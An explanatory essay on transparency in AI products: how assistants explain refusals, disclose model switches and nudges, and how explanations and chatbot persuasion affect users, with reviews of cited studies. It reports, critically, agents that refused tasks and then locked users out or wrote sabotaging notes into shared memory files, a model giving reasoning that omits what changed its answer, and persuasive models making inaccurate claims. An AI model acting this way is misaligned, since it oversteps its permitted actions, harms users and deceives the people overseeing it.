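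The experiment shows that a model can write a plausible chain of reasons that leaves out what changed its answer. It tested answers, not refusals, and newer models may do better.

Developers can test a stated reason by changing only the thing it mentions. Suppose the fitness app declines 100 requests and blames the speed of the weight loss each time. The developer sends each request again with a safe deadline, and the app now answers 70 of them. In the other 30 cases, speed was at most part of the reason. Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so the developer should resend the original requests unchanged as well. If the app answers 10 of those, the change of deadline accounts for about 60 of the 70 answers:

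70 − 10 = 60

When an outside filter stops a reply, the app should explain this instead of the model, for instance by saying "An automatic safety check stopped this reply. These checks sometimes block harmless requests." If the user asks the model what happened, the truthful answer is usually "I can't see why it was stopped." If the model instead apologized for not answering a harmful request, it might be blaming someone who had asked a medical exam question.

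False claims of inability are harder to spot because "can't" can mean either "am unable to" or "am not allowed to". OpenAI's sample refusals mostly use it in the second sense, as when the model declines to reproduce song lyrics. OpenAI rejects "I won't engage with content like that" as potentially judgmental. People also use "can't" this way, and customers understand when a shop assistant says she can't give a refund. From software, though, it may sound like a technical fault. Someone told "I can't read this file" might convert it three times before finding out that a rule forbids the assistant to open it. "This app doesn't let me open medical records" would save them that effort and is just as quick to read.

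OpenAI rules out some false excuses. When a user asks about Tiananmen Square, the model may not reply that the subject is "beyond my current scope". In another example, a user asks why the model won't write erotica. The model may say that it follows OpenAI's policies, which might change, but it may not argue that there are strong reasons for such restrictions. That argument may be an invented justification rather than a report of the rule the model follows.

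### When to keep the reason back

There are four good grounds for withholding a reason, and none of them requires a lie.

Preventing misuse is the most familiar reason for withholding an explanation. A detailed reason can show someone how to disguise a request, and sometimes even the refusal reveals information. If an assistant refuses only when a guess about its secret instructions is right, each refusal confirms the guess. Sixteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one word out of 65,536 (2¹⁶). OpenAI therefore has the model decline to say whether its instructions contain a particular word, even when they don't.

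When such a refusal would still confirm something, OpenAI allows the model to answer as if it did not know. In one example, a user describes mixing three chemicals and asks about applications, hoping to confirm a recipe for a weapon. The approved reply begins, "I'm not aware of any such applications". OpenAI classes this as a lie of omission, but the model is stating something false about its own knowledge. The reply could also reassure an innocent person who had found the recipe and wondered what it was. Refusing to identify uses for any such mixture would protect the secret without a lie, though it would frustrate chemistry students. That drawback may be too serious in chemistry, but it is minor for questions about the wording of an assistant's instructions.

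Operators also have legitimate secrets, such as the most a shop will offer to settle a complaint. OpenAI gives the example of a customer service bot told to leave refunds to store staff and to sound empathetic when explaining this. The developer allows it to share only the first instruction. The bot can say that it isn't authorised to give refunds, which is all the customer needs to know to go to the store.

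An AI sometimes can't explain a refusal without revealing personal information. For example, "I can't give you her address because she asked us to keep it from you" reveals her request, which the user may not have known about. When a user demands a yes or no on whether someone's phone number starts with a 5, OpenAI has the model explain that either answer could disclose private information.

Finally, a model that explains its refusal can accuse an innocent person, so a reason about the request is usually safer than one about the person. Someone who asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim may be desperate rather than dishonest. OpenAI has the model decline and offer help with the delayed claim. It also forbids models from questioning users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse.

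| Ground for silence | Wording to avoid | Truthful short wording |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | "I don't know of any use for that mixture." | "I don't discuss what mixtures like that could be used for." |
| Operator's secrets | "The store has no rules about that." | "I can't approve refunds here. Staff in the store can." |
| Privacy | "I don't have her number." | "I don't give out private contact details." |
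| Accusing an innocent user | "You seem to be planning a fraud." | "I don't help copy signatures, whoever is asking." |

The last wording is true only if the rule applies to everyone. If an automated check has flagged this person, the assistant could say, "I'm being more cautious than usual here, and I may have misjudged this." This tells the person that there may be a mistake to correct without spelling out the suspicion. None of the four grounds covers a reason that is merely embarrassing, such as an operator's wish to hide that a rival's product would suit the user better.

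### Switching models without notice

An app can also withhold help by passing the conversation to a weaker model. Every reply looks complete, and the weaker model may be answering as well as it can. Anthropic tells users when a flagged request moves them off Opus 5, but the safeguard that Fortune reported in Claude Fable 5 weakened answers without notice.

In October 2025, OpenAI described routing parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a different model from the one the user had selected. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, which is honest but only helps people who suspect a switch. OpenAI made the change to give better support, so the rerouted users may have lost nothing, but it still overrode their choice of model.

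There is a good argument against giving the reason in such a case. "We moved you because you seem distressed" could be wrong, or could make a bad evening worse. But the app can disclose the switch without giving the reason, as in "A different model is answering this part of the conversation." These concerns don't apply when the switch is about capacity. OpenAI says that since March 2026 it has moved paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. A notice could easily name both models and include the time the limit resets.

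Users can get less than they selected even when an app names the model correctly. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on some questions, and by mistake also shortened it for people who had selected "Extended" thinking. Until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February, these users had the right model and label but less thinking than before. A company could weaken answers on purpose in the same way, and users would find it just as hard to notice. Apps should therefore tell people whenever they are getting less than they selected, whatever the cause.

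### Refusals that act against the user

When an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, refuses a task, it can also take other actions. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects cases in which an AI system's refusal harmed the user. One agent locked someone out of their company's AI system for more than 24 hours. Others wrote notes in the memory files that agents share to stop other copies from completing the task. The post also counts as harmful any safeguard that switches to a weaker model when it detects hacking content, because that content may come from an attacker and the weaker model may be easier to fool.

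Sabotaging the memory file is a much more extreme form of partial compliance. The user may start a new agent, watch it fail, and never learn that an earlier agent caused the failure. A lockout is visible, but telling the user about it doesn't make it acceptable. hadad wants agents to stop and notify the user, and would let the company handle account bans and reports to the authorities.

The post's strongest argument is that attackers could exploit an agent that locks out users who look dangerous. Anything that triggers a refusal can come from a third party, so an attacker could get a user locked out by, for example, planting a file or forging an email. hadad adds that real criminals can isolate their agents from anything worth sabotaging, so ordinary users bear most of the harm. hadad also warns that training models to sabotage people in some cases could teach them to do so in others. That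 is plausible, but the post includes no experiment to support it, and its example of a hospital locked out of its medical records is hypothetical.

OpenAI's rules similarly forbid models to act as enforcers of law or morality, and require agents to stay within the scope the user has agreed to, even when stepping outside it seems to be in the user's interest. A notice also has to reach someone in time. If an agent is working overnight, a message about a switch to a weaker model may go unread until morning, and an attacker could exploit the weaker model before then. Pausing the task is safer than continuing with a notice, unless stopping halfway would cause damage.

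### What European law requires of platforms

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires some companies to explain the restrictions they place on users. It covers hosting services, which store information that users provide, such as web hosts, social networks and online marketplaces. When such a service removes or demotes someone's content, stops their payments, or suspends their account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give that person a "clear and specific" statement of reasons.

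The statement must identify the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or contract term it relies on, and how the person can contest it. Where relevant, it must also disclose any use of automated means. The duty does not apply if the company has no contact details for the person, if the content is deceptive commercial material posted in bulk, or if the company is carrying out certain official orders.

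Article 17 probably does not cover an assistant that declines to write a crash diet, because the assistant is withholding its own output, not restricting something the user has posted. The article could still apply to an AI company that hosts its users' work, for example if the company removes a chatbot that someone has built and shared on its site. It is less clear how far the law treats ordinary conversations with an assistant as hosted content.

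The list is still useful as a design standard because it includes things that refusals usually omit, especially the role of automation and a way to appeal. OpenAI already sets itself a similar standard for cases where a country's law forces it to remove material that its own rules would allow. Each affected reply must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the material.

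The assistant could put the essentials in the reply and the rest behind a link. A full legal statement after every refusal would be unreadable, and someone who only wanted a joke doesn't need one. In the fitness app, the reply might be, "An automatic check blocked the calorie targets in this plan because they were very low. The rest of the plan is below." The linked page would show the rule, the weight and deadline the check used, and a button for asking a person to review the decision.

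## Telling people that they are being nudged

An assistant can influence people without refusing them anything. The "start" box in the fitness app is already ticked. Anyone can untick it in a second, but some people will start the slower plan only because they never noticed the box. To be honest with users, the app should point it out. But a nudge may stop working once people know about it.

The philosopher Luc Bovens expressed this worry in 2009, when he wrote that nudges "work best in the dark". But he also held that most nudges are acceptable only if people keep control over their behaviour, so anyone who wants to unmask a nudge must be able to, as Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) summarise his view in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*. If Bovens was right on both points, designers have to choose between making a nudge honest and making it effective.

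He may not have been right about effectiveness, because a default can work in several ways. Changing it takes effort, so people may leave it alone out of inertia. They may also treat it as a recommendation from whoever set it. A message about the default could weaken the inertia by making people think, but it also makes the recommendation clearer. Some people may resist simply because they feel pushed, as reactance theory predicts.

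Besides ticking boxes, an assistant can put one suggestion at the top of a list, end a reply with a prompt such as "Shall I plan your meals too?", or remind people to take a break. Some of these nudges are harder to detect than others. A shopper can see that the fruit is at eye level, but someone who asks an assistant for nearby gyms sees only one list and can't tell why one gym came first. A follow-up prompt is easy to see, but the person may not know whether it is a useful offer or a way to keep them chatting.

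### Break reminders

ChatGPT began showing break reminders during long sessions in August 2025. Users see a pop-up saying that they have been chatting a while, with the question "is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the aim is to keep users in control of their time. The pop-up makes the nudge obvious, but it doesn't explain what counts as "a while" or how to change that. The announcement includes no figures on whether the reminders lead anyone to stop.

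Anthropic launched optional break reminders in July 2026. According to its *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, users choose how much time with Claude should pass before a reminder appears, and they can snooze or dismiss it. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes these nudges as "reminders of your own preferences". People who set a reminder already know who set it and why, which settles most of the disclosure problem. But people who never open the settings will never get one, and they may include those who would benefit most.

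Anthropic also seems to have had little baseline data for measuring the effect. Its head of wellbeing policy told Engadget, for *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard*, that the company had no internal system for measuring time spent on Claude when it began work on the feature.

The closest measured effect comes from social media. KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* describes an internal experiment that the state of Kentucky cites in a lawsuit against TikTok. Prompts about a daily time limit reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, about 1.4%. TikTok says the complaint cherry-picks quotations and relies on outdated documents. Reminders may be able to do more than this, since TikTok may not have wanted a large effect. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, citing internal documents released in US litigation, reports that TikTok's leaders would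 approve screen-time tools only if they cut use by no more than 5%.

Reminders can even increase use. *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (University of Mississippi, 2025) summarises research by Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan. They found that TikTok's break reminders led people who were less sceptical of advertising to open the app more often and use it for longer. These users saw TikTok as more authentic because it had offered to help them stop. More sceptical users largely ignored the reminders. A company that openly nudges people for their own good may therefore gain their trust without helping them follow the nudge.

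A New York law requires companion chatbots to tell users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. Researchers quoted by MSUToday (2026) urge caution about such rules because little research supports them.

A nudge can also be unplanned. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, reports that hundreds of people had described Claude urging them to rest, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning. Some users suspected a wellbeing feature, and others thought Anthropic was trying to save computing power. An Anthropic employee called it "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix. Anthropic apparently had no aim to disclose, but it could tell users in the app that Claude sometimes does this and often has the time wrong, so that they wouldn't have to guess at a motive.

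### What happens when researchers disclose a nudge

Bruns and colleagues combined 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with covert ones, covering 117 effects and 15,855 people. In a typical experiment, people find an option preselected, such as answering extra survey questions or giving part of their pay to charity. Some also see a message about the preselection.

Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones did (g = 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). If 50% of people keep a default when it is not disclosed, an effect of this size means about 55% would keep it when it is. Disclosure had no clear effect on favourable reactions, such as trust in whoever set the nudge (g = 0.04), or on unfavourable ones, such as a sense of threatened freedom (g = 0.05).

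This is evidence that disclosure does not make nudges much less effective, but the apparent gain is fragile. The table shows several estimates from the same meta-analysis as the share of people who would keep a disclosed default, assuming 50% would keep a covert one.

| Estimate | g | Share keeping the disclosed default |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all behavioural effects | 0.12 | 55% |
| Preregistered tests only | 0.04 | 52% |
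| The two field studies | 0.02 | 51% |
| Corrected for larger effects in small studies | −0.09 | 46% |
| Corrected with a selection model | 0.40 | 66% |

The two corrections shift the estimate in opposite directions. Small studies tended to report larger benefits from disclosure, a possible sign of publication bias. The first correction extends this trend to a hypothetical study with no sampling error, and its interval includes zero. The second, a selection model, estimates how much statistical significance affected a result's chance of being in the data. Its high estimate implies that significant results are missing, whereas publication bias usually removes non-significant ones. That could happen in a field that welcomes the finding that disclosure does no harm, but a few very large effects may also have distorted the model.

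Bruns and colleagues overstate their finding when they describe "a robust medium-sized positive effect" of disclosure on behaviour. The effect is 0.12, which is below the usual benchmark for a small one, and their own check shows that it isn't robust. Only some of the studies included a group that received no nudge, which researchers need to measure what a nudge adds. When Bruns and colleagues compared covert and disclosed nudges with no nudge in these studies, the advantage of disclosure disappeared.

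Much of the original advantage came from studies outside the usual policy areas (g = 0.23), several of which used messages asking participants to help the researchers. In studies on health, the environment and helping others, the average advantage was between 0.01 and 0.05. The studies in these three areas are probably a better guide to how an app's users would respond, since users have less reason to do the app's owner a favour.

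It is also unclear how much nudges achieve. Mertens and colleagues published a large meta-analysis of nudges in 2022, and Maier and colleagues replied that no evidence for nudging remained after they adjusted for publication bias. Another team saw no reason to expect large and consistent effects. If a covert nudge does nothing, disclosure cannot weaken it, so finding no difference between covert and disclosed nudges would be a poor test of Bovens's claim. Defaults may be an exception, since an earlier meta-analysis found that they had a considerable effect, though it varied widely between studies.

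### When disclosure weakens a nudge

Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021), in *Do nudges crowd out prosocial behavior?*, found the clearest case of disclosure weakening a nudge. Participants in their online experiment could donate some of a 50-cent bonus to charity. With a covert default, 62% gave something, compared with 50% when a message disclosed the default.

This was a preregistered experiment with 1,098 people, but Gråd and colleagues also tested two other nudges, a statement about what others do and a moral appeal, and disclosure made no difference to either. With roughly 160 people in each group, a gap of 12 points would occur by chance about 3% of the time if disclosure had no effect. The probability of at least one such result in three tests is about 9%:

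1 − 0.97³ ≈ 0.09

The result could therefore be a fluke. However, *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes two other experiments in which disclosure weakened a nudge. In one, people furnishing an imaginary apartment chose fewer luxury features once they knew that these were the default, but disclosure did not make them choose fewer environmentally friendly ones. In the other, a message about what other people chose encouraged participants to pick a riskier lottery, but it had less effect when the researchers disclosed the nudge.

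These nudges may have pushed people towards things they didn't particularly want, such as spending more or taking a bigger risk. Michaelsen speculates that the effect of disclosure depends on whether the nudge fits a person's values and interests. If so, a drop in compliance can be a good sign. The people who stopped donating in Gråd's experiment may have realised that they would rather keep the money, in which case the message helped them decide. They may also have stopped out of irritation, and the donation figures don't show which.

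### Whether people understand the message

Michaelsen's review also found that disclosure rarely makes nudges less effective, but many participants did not understand the disclosures. In several studies, about half or fewer could pick the correct description of the nudge from a short list.

Many participants also notice "covert" nudges. In one study, 71% of students spotted a default that nobody had pointed out. In two others, about a third of participants noticed that an option had been preselected, and this rose to almost 60% when a message told them so. The message thus changed what only about 27 in every 100 people knew. Suppose that noticing a default makes people 20 percentage points less likely to keep it. The experiment would then show a drop of only about 5 points:

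0.27 × 20 ≈ 5

A study with a few hundred participants could easily miss a difference of that size. These experiments are also better at showing the effect of telling people about a nudge than the effect of their knowing about it. However, Michaelsen mentions a few studies in which people who were aware of the nudge behaved much like everyone else, so awareness may matter little.

The message can also be a nudge itself. In a 2020 experiment by Paunov and colleagues, a disclosure's own effect was at least as large as that of the default it described. Some messages in this literature are closer to pleas than to explanations. In one, researchers told participants that by going along with the default, "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Most participants came from online panels, where they depend on researchers to approve their work and pay them, so they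 may have read such a message as an instruction.

The fitness app's disclosure could have the same problem. "We've ticked this box to give you the best chance of success" discloses the default but also adds pressure to keep it. "We ticked this box to get more people to start today" is more neutral and states the aim more precisely.

Little of the research resembles the decisions people make with an assistant's help. Of the 117 effects that Bruns and colleagues analysed, 88% concern defaults, so the evidence on list order and follow-up prompts is thin. The stakes were also low. Michaelsen calls one experiment unusually demanding because it nudged people to give away €8 of a €10 fee. People might be much less forgiving of a preselected pension fund or medical treatment, where far more is at stake.

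Many surveys that appear to show a preference for open influence compare different policies. For example, people might choose between automatic enrolment as an organ donor and a leaflet about the benefits of donating. Those who choose the leaflet may do so because it is open or because they dislike automatic enrolment. A fairer survey would describe the same default with and without a disclosure.

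### Quick and slow decisions

An average effect near zero could also result from opposite reactions cancelling out. Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, looked for such reactions by recording how long people took to decide and how prone they were to reactance. According to the 2023 working paper by Schütze and colleagues, 623 people decided how to split €10 between themselves and an environmental charity, knowing that the researchers would pay out one response in ten. Some saw a slider already set to give everything away. Some of these people also saw a sentence, in plain or bold type, explaining that the amount was preselected "so as to achieve maximal donations".

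| Outcome | No preset amount | Covert default | Disclosed default | Disclosed in bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | €4.13 | €4.27 | €4.89 | €4.92 |
| Gave the full €10 | 17% | 19% | 28% | 26% |
| Gave the full €10, quicker half | 17% | 25% | 27% | 24% |
| Gave the full €10, slower half | 16% | 13% | 30% | 29% |

The covert default had little effect, so disclosure could not have weakened it much. Disclosure made almost no difference among people who decided quickly, but the share who kept the default more than doubled among those who took longer.

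The groups are small, though. Among the slower people, 8 of 60 gave everything without the message, compared with 17 of 56 who saw it in plain type and 17 of 59 who saw it in bold. The researchers also didn't assign people to be quick or slow, and the message itself takes time to read. People spent an average of 29 seconds on the page without it, 33 with it and 37 when it was in bold. The slower half of the disclosed groups therefore probably contains more people who had read the message than the faster half, while the covert group had no message to read. A simpler explanation is that the disclosure affected the people who read it.

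Reactance had no effect on its own. But among people who took longer, those more prone to reactance were less likely to keep the default, whether or not the researchers had disclosed the default. The bold message also had less benefit for them. Some people may therefore mind a disclosure even when adding it produces no overall change.

### Finding out later

People who were told about a nudge beforehand generally did not think less of whoever set it, but people who found out afterwards sometimes did. Michaelsen describes two experiments in which people who were told about a default in advance thought no worse of the nudger than people who were not told in advance. In two others, people learned of the default only after choosing, and their opinion of the nudger fell.

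These were separate experiments, so comparing them is not a clean test of timing, but timing plausibly matters. People who hear about the ticked box in advance can untick it. If they hear a week later, they have already started the plan and may wonder what else they weren't told. Even advance notice made people feel more deceived in one study, although a follow-up study did not find this.

A company cannot count on keeping a nudge secret, because users of assistants compare screenshots and journalists report on hidden settings. Even a company that cares only about its reputation therefore has some reason to disclose a nudge early, especially since the evidence suggests that disclosure would usually do little to reduce compliance.

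### What to disclose, and when

Michaelsen proposes that people need to know at least that a nudge is present and what it is meant to get them to do. An assistant should usually explain how to avoid the nudge as well. It should also say who set the nudge if that party stands to gain. Most people don't need an explanation of the psychology, but the assistant could link to one.

| Nudge | Says too little | Gives the aim and a way out |
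|---|---|---|
| Ticked box | "Your plan is ready!" | "We ticked 'start today' to get more people started. Untick it to pick another day." |
| Order of suggestions | "Here are some gyms near you." | "Gyms that pay us come first. You can sort by distance instead." |
| Follow-up prompt | "Shall I plan your meals too?" | "This app offers a meal plan after every workout plan to get more people using it. You can turn these offers off." |
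| Break reminder | "Time for a break?" | "You asked for a reminder after 45 minutes. You can change this in settings." |

Bovens distinguished between disclosing that an organisation uses a kind of nudge and making each case visible. A line in the terms of service discloses only the general practice, and few people will remember it when they reach a pre-ticked box. The disclosure should appear next to the nudge, before the person chooses. For a nudge that appears every day, a full explanation the first time and a short label afterwards should be enough, because people will soon stop reading a long notice. A company that failed to disclose a default in time should still tell people and let them reverse the choice, but expect some of them to be annoyed.

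### Checking that people understood

A developer can test a disclosure by asking a sample of users two questions right after they choose, "Did the app select anything for you in advance?" and "What was that meant to get you to do?" People who saw no disclosure should answer the same questions, since some of them will have noticed the default anyway. Michaelsen warns against excluding people who answer wrongly from one group but not the other, because that would compare careful readers in one group with everyone in the other.

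Such a test needs about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in awareness from 33% to 60%. Detecting a change in behaviour from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 per group, and the developer would need a third group with no default to find out whether the nudge has any effect.

The developer should also ask people what they want before showing them the box. Suppose 70 of 100 users want to start their plan today and 30 would rather wait. If the developer pre-ticks the box without telling users, all 70 start today, and so do 20 of the 30 who would rather wait. With a clear disclosure, the 70 still start today, but only 5 of the other 30 do. Disclosure lowers the share who start today from 90% to 75%, and 15 more people get the start date they wanted.

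## Giving arguments and recommendations without overselling them

After pointing out the ticked box, the fitness app may also argue for starting today, or for running instead of swimming. Arguing openly is more honest than relying on an unnoticed default, but it can still mislead. A reason can help people judge whether a recommendation suits them, but it can also persuade them to accept it whether or not it does.

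### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Researchers who study AI advice call it "appropriate reliance" when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is one form of overreliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

Suppose the fitness app recommends running to 100 people. Running suits 70 of them, but the other 30 have bad knees that the app doesn't know about. The table shows how many people follow the advice, using invented numbers.

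| | Follow it without an explanation | Follow it with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Running suits them (70 people) | 56 | 60 |
| Running does not suit them (30 people) | 12 | 21 |

The explanation raises the number who follow the advice from 68 to 81. But people decide well only if they take up running when it suits them and turn it down when it doesn't, and fewer now do so:

Without an explanation: 56 + (30 − 12) = 74

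With an explanation: 60 + (30 − 21) = 69

A company that only counted acceptances could wrongly conclude that an explanation had worked, and many studies of recommendations have the same limitation. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) showed 759 Americans film recommendations with no explanation, a general one, or one that referred to films they had already seen. The personal explanations made people keener to watch the films. Explanations did much less to help with practical needs, such as judging how much they would like a film. The participants didn't watch the films, so the study can't show whether the recommendations were good.

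*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, meaning how often people followed correct advice and overrode wrong advice. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. People made slightly more good decisions overall with explanations, but according to the paper, this doesn't justify concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

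The gain depends on how often the AI is right. Take both changes at face value, and let p be the share of advice that is correct. Explanations then break even when

4.7 × p = 2.3 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.33

When an assistant is right more than a third of the time, as most useful ones are, explanations increase the number of good decisions simply by making people more likely to follow its advice. A company could therefore truthfully report that its explanations improve decisions even though nobody has become better at judging the advice. People who receive wrong advice would still be slightly worse off.

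### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the explanation is wrong too. Its 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of the AI's verdicts were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, and the other also saw a reason GPT-3 had written for each.

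A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and adding a reason lowered it further. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no better protected.

The paper's title makes the bolder claim that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones do. Deceptive explanations did move ratings further, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But people whose first rating is roughly right have much more room to move when a deceptive explanation contradicts it than when an honest one confirms it. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison. The finding that reasons strengthen wrong verdicts is better supported.

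Some explanations contained claims that would not prove the verdict even if they were true. These explanations were 0.35 points less convincing for false headlines, but the flaw had no clear effect for true ones. People therefore notice some bad arguments, but an argument can be logically valid and still start from a false claim.

Spotting a false claim takes knowledge, and even careful people make mistakes. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research, included trivia as well as headlines. One printed example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The supposedly honest explanation mentions a corrosion-proof paint, while the supposedly deceptive one correctly says that the box is bright orange. The published results cover only the headlines, so this mistake does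 not affect them.

Length alone can also make an explanation more persuasive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely an AI's answers were to be correct. In one experiment with GPT-3.5, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

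The models' internal confidence was a better guide to which answers were right than their explanations were. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

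Explanations seem to help more when they make an answer easy to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. According to other research it cites, explanations reduce overreliance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For the fitness app, "Running suits you because the pool is far from your home" is easier to check than a paragraph on metabolism, because the person knows where the pool is.

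### When reasons make people feel less in charge

In the experiments on dull tasks, giving a reason increased people's sense of autonomy (d = 0.41). *The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for AI advice. In that study, 557 business students faced ten imaginary decisions, such as whom to hire or which supplier to use, along with an AI's recommendation. Half saw a brief recommendation, and half saw six to eight bullet points explaining it.

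After each decision, students rated seven statements from 1 to 5, such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision". Ratings averaged 3.73 with detailed reasons and 3.84 without (d = −0.19). Margondai and colleagues call this a "robust transparency paradox".

The overall difference is probably not a fluke, since one this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But it is small, and "robust" is too strong. The paper reports separate results for six of the ten decisions. All six point the same way, but they are not independent, because the same students made all the decisions. Only two are statistically significant, and neither would be after a standard correction for running six tests.

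The claims about different kinds of people are weaker still. The paper reports that men lost twice as much autonomy as women, but that difference could easily be due to chance. It also reports that the effect disappears by ages 23 to 25, yet the estimated effect is largest among people aged 26 and over, a group of only 35. Students high in openness to new experiences felt slightly more autonomous when given detailed reasons, but that increase could also be chance. These results don't justify the paper's suggestion to match explanations to users' personalities.

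The sample and the measures limit the finding further. The students took part for course credit, had no stake in the imaginary companies, and may have had little experience with such decisions. At the end, they rated their autonomy in working with AI, and the two groups' ratings were almost identical (3.38 and 3.37). However, the reported statistics imply that about a third of the students did not answer. The researchers did not measure whether the students made good decisions.

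The scale also mixes autonomy with independence, which self-determination theory treats as separate. Someone persuaded by a good argument may disagree with "I would feel independent in making this choice" and still endorse the choice. Another statement, "This decision reflects my values", is closer to what the theory means by autonomy, but the paper reports only the average of all seven statements.

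There are several possible reasons why this result differs from the earlier ones, and researchers could test each of them.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons help with a task somebody else has set, but crowd out people's own thinking when the choice is theirs | Give similar reasons for a set task and for an open choice | Autonomy rises for the task and falls for the choice |
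| Eight reasons are too many | Give one reason or eight | Autonomy falls only with eight |
| The reasons all favour one option | Add the best reason against it | The loss shrinks |
| The AI gives its view first | Ask people to choose before they see the advice | The loss shrinks |
| The scale measures independence | Also ask whether people stand behind their choice | Independence falls but endorsement does not |

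If one version of the advice lowered autonomy by d = 0.19 and another had no effect, these tests would need about 870 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone runs such a study, the existing result is a reason to keep explanations short, but it is too weak to justify leaving them out.

### Why chatbots persuade

The eight bullet points also resemble the way chatbots persuade people, which is mostly by providing a lot of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. The models tried to persuade them using one of eight strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

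Giving facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average.

More persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of these were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims a person heard was therefore about seven times as high:

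22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6

5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

The inaccurate claims probably came from making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An assistant that makes fewer claims and checks them would be somewhat less persuasive, but mostly because it says less.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people, including world champion debaters. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

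The limits changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show that the number of claims alone made the difference. But the number of claims predicted persuasion very well across human and AI persuaders, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also almost unrelated to people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

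Participants had little time to check the claims. Checking 37 claims at one minute each would take 37 minutes, but the typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. For people to be able to judge an assistant's advice, it should therefore make only as many claims as they can reasonably examine.

Two findings are more encouraging. Accuracy varied widely among the newer models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a persuasive AI need not be unreliable. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, though this helps little if the person has already acted on the advice.

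### Telling people who is persuading them, and why

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. Knowing this is useful, but it does little to make people more critical. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. They told some that an AI expert had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The arguments moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

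Some earlier studies seemed to show that AI labels reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they had an AI label. But people can call an argument weak and still be persuaded by it, so changes in opinion are the better measure.

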